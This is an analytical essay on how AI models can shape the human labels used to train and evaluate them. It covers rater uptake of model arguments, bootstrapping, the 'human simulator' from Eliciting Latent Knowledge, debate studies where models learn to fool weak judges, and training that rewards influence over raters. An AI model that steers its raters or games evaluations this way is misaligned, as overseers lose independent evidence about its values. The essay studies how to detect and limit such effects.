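Some past moral changes, such as the abolition of slavery, now look like clear improvements. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tried to enable AI to learn from such changes, because they worry that models trained on today's judgments will reinforce today's moral mistakes. They collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and trained a version of the language model Llama 3 on each century's writing, to stand in for the people of that time. They then used 5,104 questions to measure each model's moral outlook on 19 dimensions.

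The researchers set three tasks for alignment methods. The first two are to keep up with values as they change and to predict later values. The third simulates a feedback loop in which an AI learns from the preferences of a model that stands in for people, and that model then trains on the AI's output. This can show whether the AI's influence pushes the stand-in's values off the path human values took in history.

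For the second and third tasks, the score for each model compares its values with those of every century:

score = Σₘ max(similarity to century k, for all k ≥ m)

Suppose there are only three centuries. A model whose similarities to them are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5 scores 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9. A model with similarities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9 scores 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7, because the last century counts in every term. The formula therefore rewards resemblance to later centuries.

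Qiu and colleagues' score treats whatever came later as progress, although they describe their approach as strictly value-neutral, with no assumption about the direction of moral progress. If people had become crueller over those nine centuries, a method would have earned points for anticipating that. The framework could help detect an AI that holds historical change back, but it can't show that the change was an improvement.

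No method was clearly best. In the feedback task, retraining the AI on each century's preferences scored 38.6 with RLHF. A method that projected past changes forward scored 39.0 with direct preference optimization, while a simpler projection scored 36.5. With RLHF, both projection methods damaged the model so badly that the researchers couldn't score it. They call the results exploratory and far from conclusive. The texts were mostly in English, and the stand-in models reflected historical trends in values only to a limited extent, possibly because Llama 3 was trained on a great deal of modern writing before it was trained to imitate earlier centuries.

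Projection would also be a risky way to produce moral labels. If approval of telling dying patients the truth had risen in every generation, the method would predict even more approval in the next one, and the AI would be trained on that prediction even though there was no new reason for telling the aunt.

A company could instead use history to check its tests of legitimate change. Carlsmith counts emotional rhetoric among the cases where nobody has a clear account of what is manipulative. A test that rejected every change caused by a moving story would probably have rejected much of the campaign against slavery. But if the test accepted every change that people later endorsed, it would also accept successful indoctrination.

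## What does agreement reached with the AI's help prove about the AI?

Companies usually test a model by comparing its answers with people's. If raters and the model both accept the lie to the dying aunt, the model seems to judge well. But if the model's arguments influenced the raters first, their labels are no longer independent evidence about the model. Treating them as independent is called circularity, and simple arithmetic gives an idea of how much it matters.

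### Five raters or one argument

Suppose the question about the aunt has a right answer, yes or no, and each of five raters finds it 70% of the time. At first, the company thinks both answers equally likely. A rater is 7/3 times as likely to say yes if yes is right as if it is wrong. If the raters judge independently, these factors multiply, so five votes for yes multiply the odds by

(7/3)⁵ ≈ 69

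and the company can be almost 99% sure of the answer.

Now suppose all five read an argument from an AI that is also right 70% of the time and simply follow it. Together, their votes multiply the odds by only 7/3, as a single vote would, which leaves the company 70% sure.

Real raters probably fall somewhere between judging independently and always following the AI. If each one follows the AI half the time and otherwise judges independently, five votes for yes multiply the odds that yes is correct by about 9. It would take 13 such votes to match the evidence from five independent ones, even though unanimous votes are more common when raters follow the AI. Five raters all agree 17% of the time if they judge independently, 35% if they follow the AI half the time, and 100% if they always follow it.

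Raters who never use the AI aren't fully independent of one another either. They may have had similar upbringings or been asked the same misleading question, so 69 is an upper limit. But those influences don't come from the model the company is testing.

Agreement with raters is weaker evidence of a model's accuracy when the raters sometimes follow the model. Suppose the model is either right 90% of the time or guessing. Independent raters who are right 70% of the time would agree with the good model on 66% of questions and with the guessing one on 50%, so the company could easily tell the two apart with a few hundred questions. If the raters follow the model half the time, agreement rises to 83% for the good model and 75% for the guessing one. The company can still tell them apart, but only if it knows how often raters follow the model, because a guessing model whose raters follow it 66%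 of the time would also score 83%.

In the tagging experiment by Schroeder and colleagues, GPT-4's F1 score rose from 0.47 to 0.79 even though its tags did not change.

### Predictions that help to make themselves true

To test whether its model understands people's considered moral views, a company might give it the harder task of predicting what raters will say after considering the arguments. But if the model also writes the arguments, it is partly predicting its own effect on the raters.

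Suppose the raters' own view is h, the model predicts p and argues for p, and uptake is a. The raters' assisted rating is then (1 − a)h + ap, so

error of the prediction = (1 − a) × |p − h|

If raters would mark the lie 40 without help and the model predicts 60, the model is wrong by 20 points. If its help moves them halfway to its prediction, an uptake of one half, they mark 50 and the model seems wrong by only 10. At an uptake of 90%, it seems wrong by 2. At the 11% estimated from the laptop dilemma, it still seems wrong by almost 18, so a company whose raters resist the model this well has little to worry about on a single question.

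A model can more easily make its own prediction come true when raters are closely divided. Suppose 48 of 100 raters would accept the lie without help, and the model's arguments can change seven minds in either direction. If the model predicts that most will accept the lie and argues for accepting it, 55 accept it. If it predicts that most will reject the lie and argues for rejecting it, 59 reject it. Since either prediction would come true, a correct prediction doesn't show what most raters thought beforehand.

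The sociologist Robert Merton called this a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. His example was a sound bank that fails because its customers believe a rumour that it is failing and withdraw their money. Nobody has to intend the result. A model that sincerely misjudged its raters and then argued for its mistaken prediction would produce the same record of successful predictions.

### Using a source to check itself

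Jonathan Vogel's *Reliabilism Leveled* (2000) introduced a close parallel in a driver called Roxanne, whose reasoning philosophers call bootstrapping. Roxanne trusts her petrol gauge without knowing whether it is reliable. Whenever she sees it read "full", she concludes that the tank is full and therefore that the gauge was right this time. After many such readings she decides that the gauge is reliable, although she has never looked in the tank.

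A company does something similar if its model's argument persuades the raters that the lie is acceptable and the company then counts their labels as a success for the model.

Bootstrapping goes wrong because the check can't fail. Roxanne's beliefs come from the gauge, so a broken gauge would match them just as often as a working one. No number of matches therefore changes the odds that the gauge works. The double counting in the lock-in theorem is a related mistake, in which people and an AI each treat their own view, repeated back to them, as independent evidence.

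William Alston, in *Epistemic Circularity* (1986), studied arguments that don't assume their conclusion outright but whose premises we can accept only by relying on it. One such argument is that our senses are reliable because they have been right so often, when we know they were right only by using them. Alston thought that such an argument can still justify a belief if the source really is reliable. But people with an unreliable source can make the same argument. A fortune-teller could compile a perfect record for a crystal ball by using the ball to check its own readings.

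Stewart Cohen put the problem more generally in *Basic Knowledge and the Problem of Easy Knowledge* (2002). If a source can give us knowledge before we have any reason to think it reliable, we can apparently use it to learn that it is reliable, and that seems too easy.

Some circular support must be harmless, or nobody could trust their eyes. In *Epistemic Circularity: Malignant and Benign* (2004), Michael Bergmann argued that it is harmless when nobody has a reason to doubt the source, and harmful when the argument is supposed to settle a doubt. A company that tests a model before training on its arguments is trying to settle a doubt, so on Bergmann's account circular support for the model would be harmful.

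Circular reasoning also does less harm if outside evidence could contradict it. Touch can contradict sight, which is partly why we trust both. If a model tells a rater that the aunt has a day to live, and the rater can read the doctors' note, the rater no longer has to rely on the model for that fact. But the rater can't learn from the note that the model left out the daughter abroad.

### Would the label have been different if the model had been wrong?

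Dale and Saad give an example that helps show what independence requires. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief might still be true, and one species of baobab does grow wild there. But you have lost your justification for it, because the pill would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.

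A label supports the model's view only if the rater would probably have answered differently had the model been wrong. If the model's arguments would have moved the rater to 55 however bad the lie was, that rating may be right, but it doesn't support the model's view.

An argument is usually better than a pill because people can examine it. A rater who changed their mind because of the doctors' forecast can explain why it matters, and would have ignored a forecast about another patient. Still, in the trolley experiment by Krügel and colleagues, a bare recommendation had about as much effect as one with an argument, so some labels that seem to result from an argument may not depend on its reasons.

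Writing about evolutionary debunking, Dale and Saad distinguish global arguments, which cast doubt on all our moral beliefs, from local ones, which target only some. They consider global arguments the least plausible, partly because it may be more reasonable to reject such an argument than to overhaul so many beliefs. Similarly, evidence that a model shifted the labels on deathbed lies is a reason to doubt those labels, but not everything the raters believe about honesty.

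The other distinction is whether a debunked belief can be corrected. Someone who took the pill can look up baobabs in a reference book, while a rater can reconsider the aunt's case but has no such book to consult.

Evolutionary debunking arguments also cast doubt on labels that no AI has influenced, so raw ratings can be wrong even when they are independent of the model. They are useful for testing the model because it could not have shifted them toward its own answers.

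### Moral truth or the belief that the model helped to form?

Alignment researchers call a version of this problem the human simulator. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault while people watch through a camera. They train the AI to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. It might learn to report what it knows about the diamond, or it might become a human simulator, which answers with whatever a person watching the camera feed would believe. The answers would be the same until a thief stole the diamond and taped a photograph of it over the lens.

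When raters label moral questions after reading a model's arguments, those arguments can themselves mislead the raters. Suppose raters label 1,000 questions this way and get 800 right. A model that always gives the right answer matches 80% of the labels, while a model that perfectly predicts the raters' answers matches 100%. Training on these labels would therefore push the model towards becoming a human simulator, which predicts people's answers, including their mistakes.

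If all 1,000 labels were right, both models would score 100%, and the score again would not distinguish them. New questions don't solve the problem if the raters who label them have read the same model's arguments.

Someone can open the vault and look inside. We can't check the answers to moral questions directly in this way, except perhaps on a constructivist view, which would say that a model that predicts the outcome of good reflection is exactly what the company wants. But the high score shows only that the model can predict the outcome of the reflection that actually took place, while people were reading the model's own arguments.

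### Is it enough if everything fits together?

One reply is that it is unreasonable to demand an independent check in ethics. Nobody has direct access to moral truth, so the best anyone can do is bring judgments, principles and factual beliefs into agreement. On this view, a moral belief is justified by how well the whole system fits together. Brophy argues that alignment training already resembles this method, which is called wide reflective equilibrium. Developers start with messy human judgments, filter them, write principles to organise them, test the principles on hard cases and revise.

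Brophy answers two old objections to reflective equilibrium. R. M. Hare and Richard Brandt complained that the method may only make people's existing prejudices more consistent. Brophy replies that theories from fields such as psychology bring in outside evidence, which can overturn even strong intuitions. Others object that people could reach several different but equally coherent equilibria. Brophy suggests comparing them as scientists compare theories, by how much they explain, how simple they are and how well they fit the facts.

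Both answers work only if some of the evidence is independent of the model, which could influence every part of the system. Its arguments can influence the raters' judgments. It can influence the principles, since according to Askell and colleagues, Claude models gave feedback on drafts of Claude's constitution and often wrote first drafts of passages. It can also influence the background theories, if a company relies on it to summarise the research on dying patients. All three may then fit together because one model shaped them, which makes their fit weak evidence, just as agreement among five raters is when they all followed the same argument.

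Brophy thinks that current methods fall short of reflective equilibrium because developers rarely revise their principles in light of judgments about cases. Revising them more often would make alignment more like the method Rawls described, but it would also let labels shaped by the AI's arguments influence the principles.

### Coherence as a training method

Qiu, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization*, put the idea of coherence into mathematical form. They wanted to explain why language models can sometimes become more accurate without any human labels. Their answer is that methods such as debate look for a set of answers that fit together according to the model's earlier training. The coherence of a set of answers is

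coherence = log₂ P(answer 1) + log₂ P(answer 2, given answer 1) + …

which is the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the whole set.

Their example supposes that 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips, and nobody else uses it. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on chips are each more popular, at 35%, but only 17.5% of people choose both. Mustard and ketchup are therefore better guesses than mayonnaise when each food is considered separately, but mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer for the pair.

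Suppose a model gives a 45% probability to condoning both the lie to the aunt and a similar lie to a frightened child, 45% to rejecting both, and 5% to each mixed pair. Looking for coherence rules out the mixed pairs, which is useful if the two cases really are alike, but it can't choose between condoning both lies and rejecting both. Then suppose that training on argument-assisted labels changes the probabilities to 50% for condoning both and 40% for rejecting both. The most coherent answer is now always to condone both lies, so a small shift that came from the model's own arguments has become a firm and consistent view.

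Qiu and colleagues are explicit that the supervision comes from the pretrained model, which has already learned from a vast amount of text. They prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the accuracy of the answers their method selects is at least

1 − √((2G + 2 log₂(1/δ)) / N)

Here N is the number of correct labels available, and G is −2 times the coherence of the right answers, plus about 1.4. The guarantee is stronger when the model gives the right answers a higher probability. With 1,000 correct labels and δ at 5%, the method has at least a 95% chance of getting 77% or more right if it takes 10 bits to describe all the right answers using the model. If it takes 100 bits, the 77% falls to 36%.

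This is encouraging for subjects where the training text already contains the truth in a recognisable pattern, but moral questions may not be among them. For a model trained only on writing from 1700, accepting slavery might cohere very well with the rest of its training text. The theorem also assumes that the N labels are correct. If the company uses argument-assisted labels instead, the formula bounds how often the model agrees with the raters it influenced.

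Debate can't fully solve this problem either. Qiu and colleagues show that when copies of a model argue opposite sides and keep revising their arguments in response to each other, they settle on arguments that fit together by that model's standards. The copies are not independent sources, though an outside judge may add something independent.

The paper also addresses a dispute among philosophers about whether beliefs may support each other. The formula above allows support in only one direction, because each answer depends only on the answers before it. A related method scores each answer given all the others. With the invented probabilities of 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, the one-way score for condoning both lies is about −1.15 bits, with −1 from the first answer and −0.15 from the second. The two-way score is about −0.30, because each answer is 90% likely given the other and the score leaves out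 how likely either is on its own. Critics of two-way support worry about this circularity.

### Firmer verdicts without better judgment

*Consistency Is Not Validity* (De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet, 2026) tests whether training a model to argue well and judge consistently improves its moral answers. It should if coherence is a good sign of sound judgment. The study was done at Google DeepMind with Gemma-4 4B, a small open model.

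The study's 156 dilemmas came from four nineteenth-century novels, and a logic program checked that nobody could fulfil both of the conflicting duties. The model argued about each dilemma from five perspectives, such as Kant's ethics or utilitarianism, and wrote eight arguments each time. The same model then judged every pair of arguments twice, with their order swapped, and training rewarded the arguments that won.

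Before training, the AI was a reasonable judge of human-written arguments. When its verdict on a pair was the same whichever argument came first, it chose the argument people preferred 78.5% of the time. Training then changed its moral answers as follows.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes when the options swap places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect or hedged advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
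| Accepts the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model had become more consistent and direct but slightly worse on the one test with clear right answers. If a nephew wrote that the whole family knows his aunt couldn't bear the truth, a model like this would give him a firm verdict and be a little less likely than before to ask how the family knows.

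De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts starts from the easiest premise available, which is whatever the user has just said. They didn't test this explanation directly, but another result fits it. When they showed the model four worked examples instead of training it, its verdicts changed with the order only 2.1% of the time, and it accepted the user's framing in 29% of cases.

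The gain in consistency was also narrow. On human-written arguments, changing the order led the trained model to contradict its own judgment in 38.5% of pairs, up from 29.9% before training.

The experiment used one small model, trained each version only once, and had no people assess the new arguments. It also had no run in which a separate judge chose the winners, so De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues can't say whether self-judging caused the problem or whether any reward for good arguments would have. Testing whether a verdict survives a change of order is still a sensible way to catch unstable judgments, but the result shows that a model can learn to pass that test without judging any better.

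### What Claude's agreement with its constitution is worth

Anthropic hopes that Claude will come to agree with its constitution. Askell and colleagues call the goal a kind of reflective equilibrium, in which Claude, after careful reflection, endorses the document's core values. They want this mainly because they think values that Claude has examined and endorsed should be more robust than values imposed from outside, which can crack under pressure or be "rationalized away".

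The document bases trust in Claude's judgment on evidence other than Claude's agreement. It warns that training may have given Claude mistaken beliefs or flawed values without Claude knowing. It says people usually trust someone's judgment as far as direct checks or a track record allow, and that people and AI still need to develop such checks for AI. It asks Claude to support human oversight even if Claude doesn't accept the reasons for it. These precautions would be less necessary if Claude's agreement were good evidence that its values were sound.

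Claude's endorsement of a principle it was trained on can be weak evidence that the principle is sound. Suppose that after such training, Claude endorses a sound principle 99% of the time and a flawed one 97% of the time. An endorsement then multiplies the odds that the principle is sound by 99/97, or about 1.02. Asking a hundred times would add little, because every answer would come from the same trained model.

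Disagreement would be more informative than agreement. On the same invented numbers, Claude objects to a sound principle 1% of the time and to a flawed one 3% of the time, so an objection triples the odds that the principle is flawed. Askell and colleagues say they want to hear about disagreements, and they currently collect feedback on the constitution from Claude models. An objection is useful evidence because it goes against Claude's training. If each Claude model ranks the replies that train the next one and marks down those that question the constitution, objections will become rarer whether or not the constitution improves.

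## How can arguments be shown to raters without steering them?

A label given with the help of a model's argument is better evidence about the model if the rater could easily have rejected the argument. How easy that is depends partly on what the company shows the rater, and when. Researchers have tested several ways of presenting AI help, mostly on factual questions, where they can check whether people were right to follow the AI.

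### Evidence without a verdict

The most detailed test is the fact-checking study by Jain and colleagues. Three trained fact-checkers had labelled each of its 1,918 sentences, which came from Gemini's replies to real users. The AI assistant split a sentence into claims, searched the web, copied quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence, took the most common verdict, and used the share of runs that gave that verdict as the AI's confidence.

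Over the whole set, the AI was right 87.7% of the time and people recruited online 75.1%. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or less, it was right only 60.5% of the time, and the majority verdict of people working alone was about 11 points more accurate. These sentences most need a human judge, so Jain and colleagues looked for the kind of help that would improve people's judgments of them.

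The study consisted of ten experiments, each with a separate group of about 72 people. One group worked alone. Eight saw different parts of the AI's output, ranging from search results only to the full output, including its verdict and confidence. The last saw two full outputs that argued for opposite verdicts. Only search results with quoted evidence raised accuracy significantly. The table gives the share of correct ratings for three of the groups.

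| What raters saw | All 280 sentences | Where the AI was right | Where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and evidence | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 69.8% | 86% | about 45% |

(The 45% is an estimate from the other figures in its row.)

Showing raters evidence helped where the AI was right and did no harm where it was wrong. Adding reasoning and verdicts helped even more where the AI was right, but where it was wrong, raters did much worse than people working alone. A verdict with a confidence score also caused this over-reliance, in which raters follow AI assistance that is wrong when they would have done better alone. A verdict by itself, or reasoning without a verdict, did no statistically significant harm, although at least one of these results came close to significance.

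The two opposed cases caused no over-reliance, but they didn't help either. Raters who saw them were 64.9% accurate, not significantly different from people working alone. These raters may have ignored the cases, since they had twice as much text to read as any other group, and nobody had trained the model to argue both sides.

Jain and colleagues then kept the AI's verdict on the 1,638 sentences where it was more confident, and used the majority verdict of raters with evidence on the other 280. This combination was right 91.3% of the time, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone and 89.3% when the raters had no help. Some of the gain may come from practice, because the raters with evidence included people who had taken part in earlier rounds.

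Practice mattered in a later round, when people working alone reached 82.7% accuracy on the whole set and evidence no longer improved their ratings of the 280 hard sentences. Showing them everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on those sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%. A company that tests its AI assistance on new raters therefore can't assume that the result will still hold after three months. Raters still over-relied on reasoning and verdicts when offered a bonus worth an hour's pay for getting at least 80% right.

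### Do two sides cancel out?

One turn from each side is a very short debate, and proposals for debate usually involve several rounds. In *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, Irving and Askell argued that debate can help strong judges reach answers they could not have reached alone, because they can check arguments they would never have thought of. But a judge who accepts anything that supports a prejudice rewards debaters for appealing to it. Irving and Askell suggested that debate might work for judges above some threshold of ability and fail below it. They called this only an intuition and added that the threshold might vary by question.

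Results with AI judges partly fit the idea. Kenton and colleagues found that a model in training learned to fool a weaker judge sooner, but that an extra round of debate could make up for the judge's weakness. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), the judges' instructions included either a true or a false belief about a scientific topic. After Claude Sonnet 4 read a debate on that topic, its accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% if it had started with the true belief and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% if it had started with the false one. That looks like amplification, but three of the four other commercial models became more accurate with either belief. The judges may also have been following their instructions rather than weighing the arguments.

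Debate between AIs has helped people judge claims more than advice from a single AI has. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 Americans, half of whom accepted mainstream views on COVID-19 and half of whom were sceptical of them. They judged claims such as whether homemade cloth masks filter less well than surgical ones. In some sessions two copies of GPT-4o argued for opposite answers, and in others one copy argued for an answer picked at random. Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, with a gain of about seven points in both groups. With a single adviser, accuracy went from 61.4% to 60.0%.

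Carro and colleagues also tested 507 people on ten topics that few of them knew much about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each person chose between two statements, read one exchange and chose again. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser changed it little (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

This result is weaker than it looks. The debate group began below the 50% that guessing would give, so if many of them were guessing, guessing again could explain some of the rise. The two groups' final scores also differ by only nine points, which chance could easily produce with roughly a hundred people in each group. Combining several people's votes, weighted by their confidence, gave the highest accuracy (65.3%). Letting people discuss the debate with one another did not improve accuracy.

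Style can also sway the people judging a debate. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people judge AI debates about detective stories. Rewriting one side's arguments with devices such as jargon or extra length moved verdicts 8.6 points towards that side, whether or not it accused the real culprit.

A model may also argue better for one side than the other. An earlier experiment by Carro's team, *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), found that models argued more persuasively for the side they already favoured. The judges were also models, so people may react differently. A rater who saw a moving case for lying to the dying aunt next to a perfunctory one for telling her the truth would probably still think the presentation was balanced.

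Even two equally good arguments can steer a rater, because somebody has to choose which positions they support. Suppose a rater's initial rating is 40, and their final rating gives 40% of the weight to that initial rating and 30% to each argument's position. If the arguments are for 20 and 80, the final rating is 46. If they are for 40 and 100, it is 58. Whoever chose the positions has moved the label by 12 points without favouring either side.

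Debate also seems to need debaters who know something that the judge doesn't. On code and logic puzzles, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* found that debate helped only when the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. An AI may well know more than a rater about how dying patients react to bad news, but it is much less clear that the AI is a better judge of whether the aunt's peace of mind outweighs her right to an answer.

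### Asking for a judgment first

A company could ask raters for a rating before showing them any arguments, so that they have a view of their own to compare with the arguments. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which requiring a first decision reduced over-reliance, though this step doesn't eliminate it.

Rahman and colleagues had every judge record an answer before the AI said anything. In 140 sessions, the judge started out right and a single adviser argued for the wrong answer. The judge was still right afterwards in only 49.3% of them. About 10% of judges switched even when the adviser agreed with their correct answer, which leaves about 40 percentage points for the adviser's influence. Judges switched more often when they started out wrong and the adviser argued for the right answer, with 74.7% correcting themselves.

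Expertise doesn't seem to prevent this either. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave their own estimates and then revised them after seeing an AI's. On average, they moved about halfway toward the AI's estimate (a weight of 0.51), and they moved further under time pressure. Raters paid by the task are often under time pressure too.

Asking raters first does preserve "I don't know" answers, which AI help almost eliminates. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports an experiment with 853 people, some of whom received AI advice whether they wanted it or not. Without advice, people declined to give a judgment about 35% of the time. With it, they declined about 1% of the time, and rewards for accuracy raised that only to 7%. If a third of raters can't decide whether the lie to the aunt is acceptable, a model trained on their labels should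 learn that the question is hard, but a company that asks only after showing the argument may never find out that they were undecided.

The first rating is also needed to calculate uptake, so it is worth collecting even if it doesn't protect raters from being steered. But some raters may defend a hasty first rating of 40 because they have already committed to it, and then dismiss the doctors' forecast along with the rest of the argument.

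### More models, or human writers

If one model's arguments may be slanted, a company could show raters arguments from several models. This helps only to the extent that the models make different mistakes. *SLMJury* (2026) tested small language models as judges of whether answers were correct. The best single judge was right 89.55% of the time, and the best of ten three-model juries was right 89.61% of the time, because the top judges shared most of their mistakes. Mixing models also helped only slightly on the divisive moral dilemmas that Russo and colleagues studied.

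Some results with AI judges are more favourable to variety. Carro and colleagues had panels of seven AI judges discuss a debate and then answer again. When all seven were copies of one model, their accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. When the panel mixed several models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. In the uniform panels, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer about twice as often as an incorrect one, and in the mixed panels the reverse was true. The mixed judges also had different made-up personalities, so the experiment can't show which difference mattered. These models also judged the arguments rather than writing them, so the results support using several sources of arguments only by analogy.

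People are a more independent source of arguments than the model being trained. A human writer may be slanted too, but training the model on the resulting labels doesn't change how that writer argues in the next round. Irving and Askell proposed experiments with people as both debaters and judge, because the AI of 2019 couldn't debate in ordinary language. Kenton and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which debate helped judges when skilled people argued but not when GPT-4 did. AI has probably closed that gap with skilled human debaters, since the debaters that helped people in Carro's experiment were copies of Claude Opus 4.5.

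Human writers are slow, but a company can show the same arguments to many raters. Suppose it wants four short arguments on each of 1,000 moral questions, and each takes 20 minutes to write. That is about 1,300 hours. If 100 raters then spend 15 minutes on each question, the rating takes 25,000 hours, so writing the arguments adds about 5% to the hours. Making sure the writers don't ask a chatbot for help is harder.

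In one of Irving and Askell's informal trials, two experts debated a question in theoretical computer science in front of a layperson, who believed the one who was lying. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest expert never found out. In a second debate, the judge could ask questions throughout, which fixed the problem. But Rahman's judges could also question their single adviser, and a wrong adviser still misled many of them. Questions expose misunderstandings more easily than omissions, because a rater has to suspect that something is missing before asking about it.

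### Does it help to say that an AI wrote it?

Telling raters that an argument came from an AI is the easiest safeguard, but on its own it seems to do very little. In the tagging experiment from *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, when GPT-4's suggestions were labeled "from AI", annotators followed them about as often, found them about as helpful and took almost exactly the same time per excerpt.

Jain and colleagues gave stronger warnings, showing every assisted group the help in a box that described it as experimental and AI-generated, with notes in several places that it could mislead. Over-reliance still occurred. No group saw the same help without the warnings, so the warnings may have reduced over-reliance. Which source was named hardly mattered in the moral experiments by Krügel and by Landes.

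This is not very surprising, because raters who see only "from AI" don't know which consideration to doubt or what the model left out. A more specific notice might work better, for instance "The model listed seven considerations about the aunt and chose these three," with a link to the other four. None of these experiments tested that. Raters should know the source in any case, since they can't properly endorse a judgment later without knowing where its reasons came from.

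### From factual questions to moral ones

The lesson from fact-checking may not apply directly, so showing raters evidence about the aunt and leaving out the verdict may not be enough for a company to trust the labels. There is reason to expect some benefit, because most of the effect in the trolley and laptop experiments seems to have come from the recommendation itself. Leaving it out may therefore remove much of what raters copy.

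But over-reliance can be defined only where the right answer is known. Jain and colleagues could compare ratings where the AI was right with ratings where it was wrong. Without known answers, they could have measured only how often raters agreed with the AI. Based on the figures in the table, agreement was about 58% for raters working alone, 62% for those shown evidence and 74% for those who also saw reasoning and verdicts. Nobody could tell from these rates that the second group had improved, or that the third had gained in some places and lost badly in others. Jain and colleagues name moral reasoning as an area where there may be no good way to get trusted labels.

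Routing questions by confidence has the same weakness. In the fact-checking study, the researchers could verify that the AI's confidence tracked its accuracy. A model that condones the lie in all 50 runs may be consistently wrong. The study also took about 85% of its final labels directly from the AI. Doing the same on moral questions would train the next model mostly on its predecessor's opinions.

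The choice of evidence also influences raters more on moral questions than on factual ones. A quotation about the vitamin C in strawberries either supports a claim about strawberries or it doesn't, and raters in the study could search for other evidence themselves. But which facts bear on the aunt's case depends on what matters morally. Somebody who thinks mainly about suffering will look for studies of anxiety in dying patients, while somebody who thinks mainly about autonomy will look for studies of what patients wish they had been told. Leaving out the verdict doesn't remove this influence, because a rater who sees only the anxiety studies can still be steered by them and has no verdict to resist.

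Letting raters request the evidence would give them back some of that choice. They could ask what the aunt already knows, or whether she has said what she would want. They would probably ask for less than a good assistant could offer, and a rater who has never sat with a dying person may not know what to ask.

A company can partly check moral ratings without knowing the right ones. Irving and Askell discuss an experiment in which employers received CVs that were identical except for names that sounded either white or African American. Nobody knows whether a given applicant deserved the job, but most people would agree that the answer shouldn't depend on the name. A company could test moral ratings in the same way, by showing some raters the argument about the aunt's fear in plain words and others the same argument at twice the length and full of medical jargon. If the second group rates the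 lie nine points higher, the difference comes from the style rather than the reasons.

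## What can be done in data collection and training to keep the loop in check?

Even carefully presented arguments will move some ratings, so a company also has to measure the effect and stop it from building up. The possible causes are uptake, slant, carry-over, and training that rewards a model for influencing its raters, and no single measure deals with all four. Researchers have tested most of the measures below on problems such as reading X-rays and collecting virtual apples, but not on moral labels.

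| Measure | What it does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Unassisted control set | Shows how far uptake and slant together have moved the labels | Many labels collected without help |
| Random assignment of arguments | Measures uptake, and stops a model from picking the most persuasive argument | Some raters see weaker arguments |
| Records of each argument's source | Let the company find and recheck affected labels | Sensitive data about who is easily persuaded |
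| Arguments from an older or separate model | Stop training from rewarding the arguments' author | A fixed slant that raters can't correct |
| Full spread of labels | Avoids the enlarged shifts that majority votes produce | More raters per question |
| Changes to training | Reduce the reward for influence | Lost capability, and lost good influence |

### How many unassisted labels are enough?

An unassisted control set consists of labels that raters give without AI help, which the company keeps for comparison. If the company chooses at random which raters work without help, any difference between the two groups' labels should come only from the help and chance.

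Suppose 500 raters judge a reply that condones the lie to the dying aunt, and 60% approve it. Another 500 read the model's arguments first, and 68% approve it. To see whether chance could explain the gap, divide it by its standard error, which is how much such gaps typically vary:

z = (0.68 − 0.60) / √(0.60 × 0.40 / 500 + 0.68 × 0.32 / 500) ≈ 2.6

By convention, a z above 1.96 counts as significant. If the arguments had no effect, a gap this large would appear less than 1% of the time.

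Smaller shifts are much harder to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a shift of size Δ, each group needs about

n ≈ 15.7 × p(1 − p) / Δ²

labels, where p is the approval rate without help. An 8-point shift needs about 590 labels per group and a 2-point shift needs roughly 9,400. At 15 minutes a label, the control group alone would then take 2,350 hours.

A shift of 2 points a round could add up to 20 points after ten rounds, and a company that compares each round only with the previous one would probably miss it. Detecting the accumulated shift takes fewer labels. After five rounds the shift would be 10 points, and about 380 labels per group would usually reveal it, if the company has unassisted labels from before the first round to compare against.

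These figures assume that every label comes from a different person. If 50 raters each judge ten similar questions, and each rater's labels correlate with one another at 0.1, then the 500 labels carry about as much information as 260 independent ones. The z of 2.6 falls to 1.9, which is no longer significant.

Comparing the same people's work with and without AI help keeps differences between people from affecting the result. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 Hungarian high-school students check 50 knee X-rays for osteoarthritis, once with an AI classifier and once without it, in random order and 28 days apart. In the AI session, the students recorded their own diagnosis before they saw the classifier's.

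The researchers first scored the students against labels from the same public collection that the classifier had learned from. By that standard, AI help raised accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3%. A radiologist and two doctors training in radiology then graded the X-rays independently and judged 23 of the 50 too uncertain to call. On the other 27, AI help raised accuracy only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a gain that chance could explain. Most of the apparent benefit came from X-rays without a clear answer.

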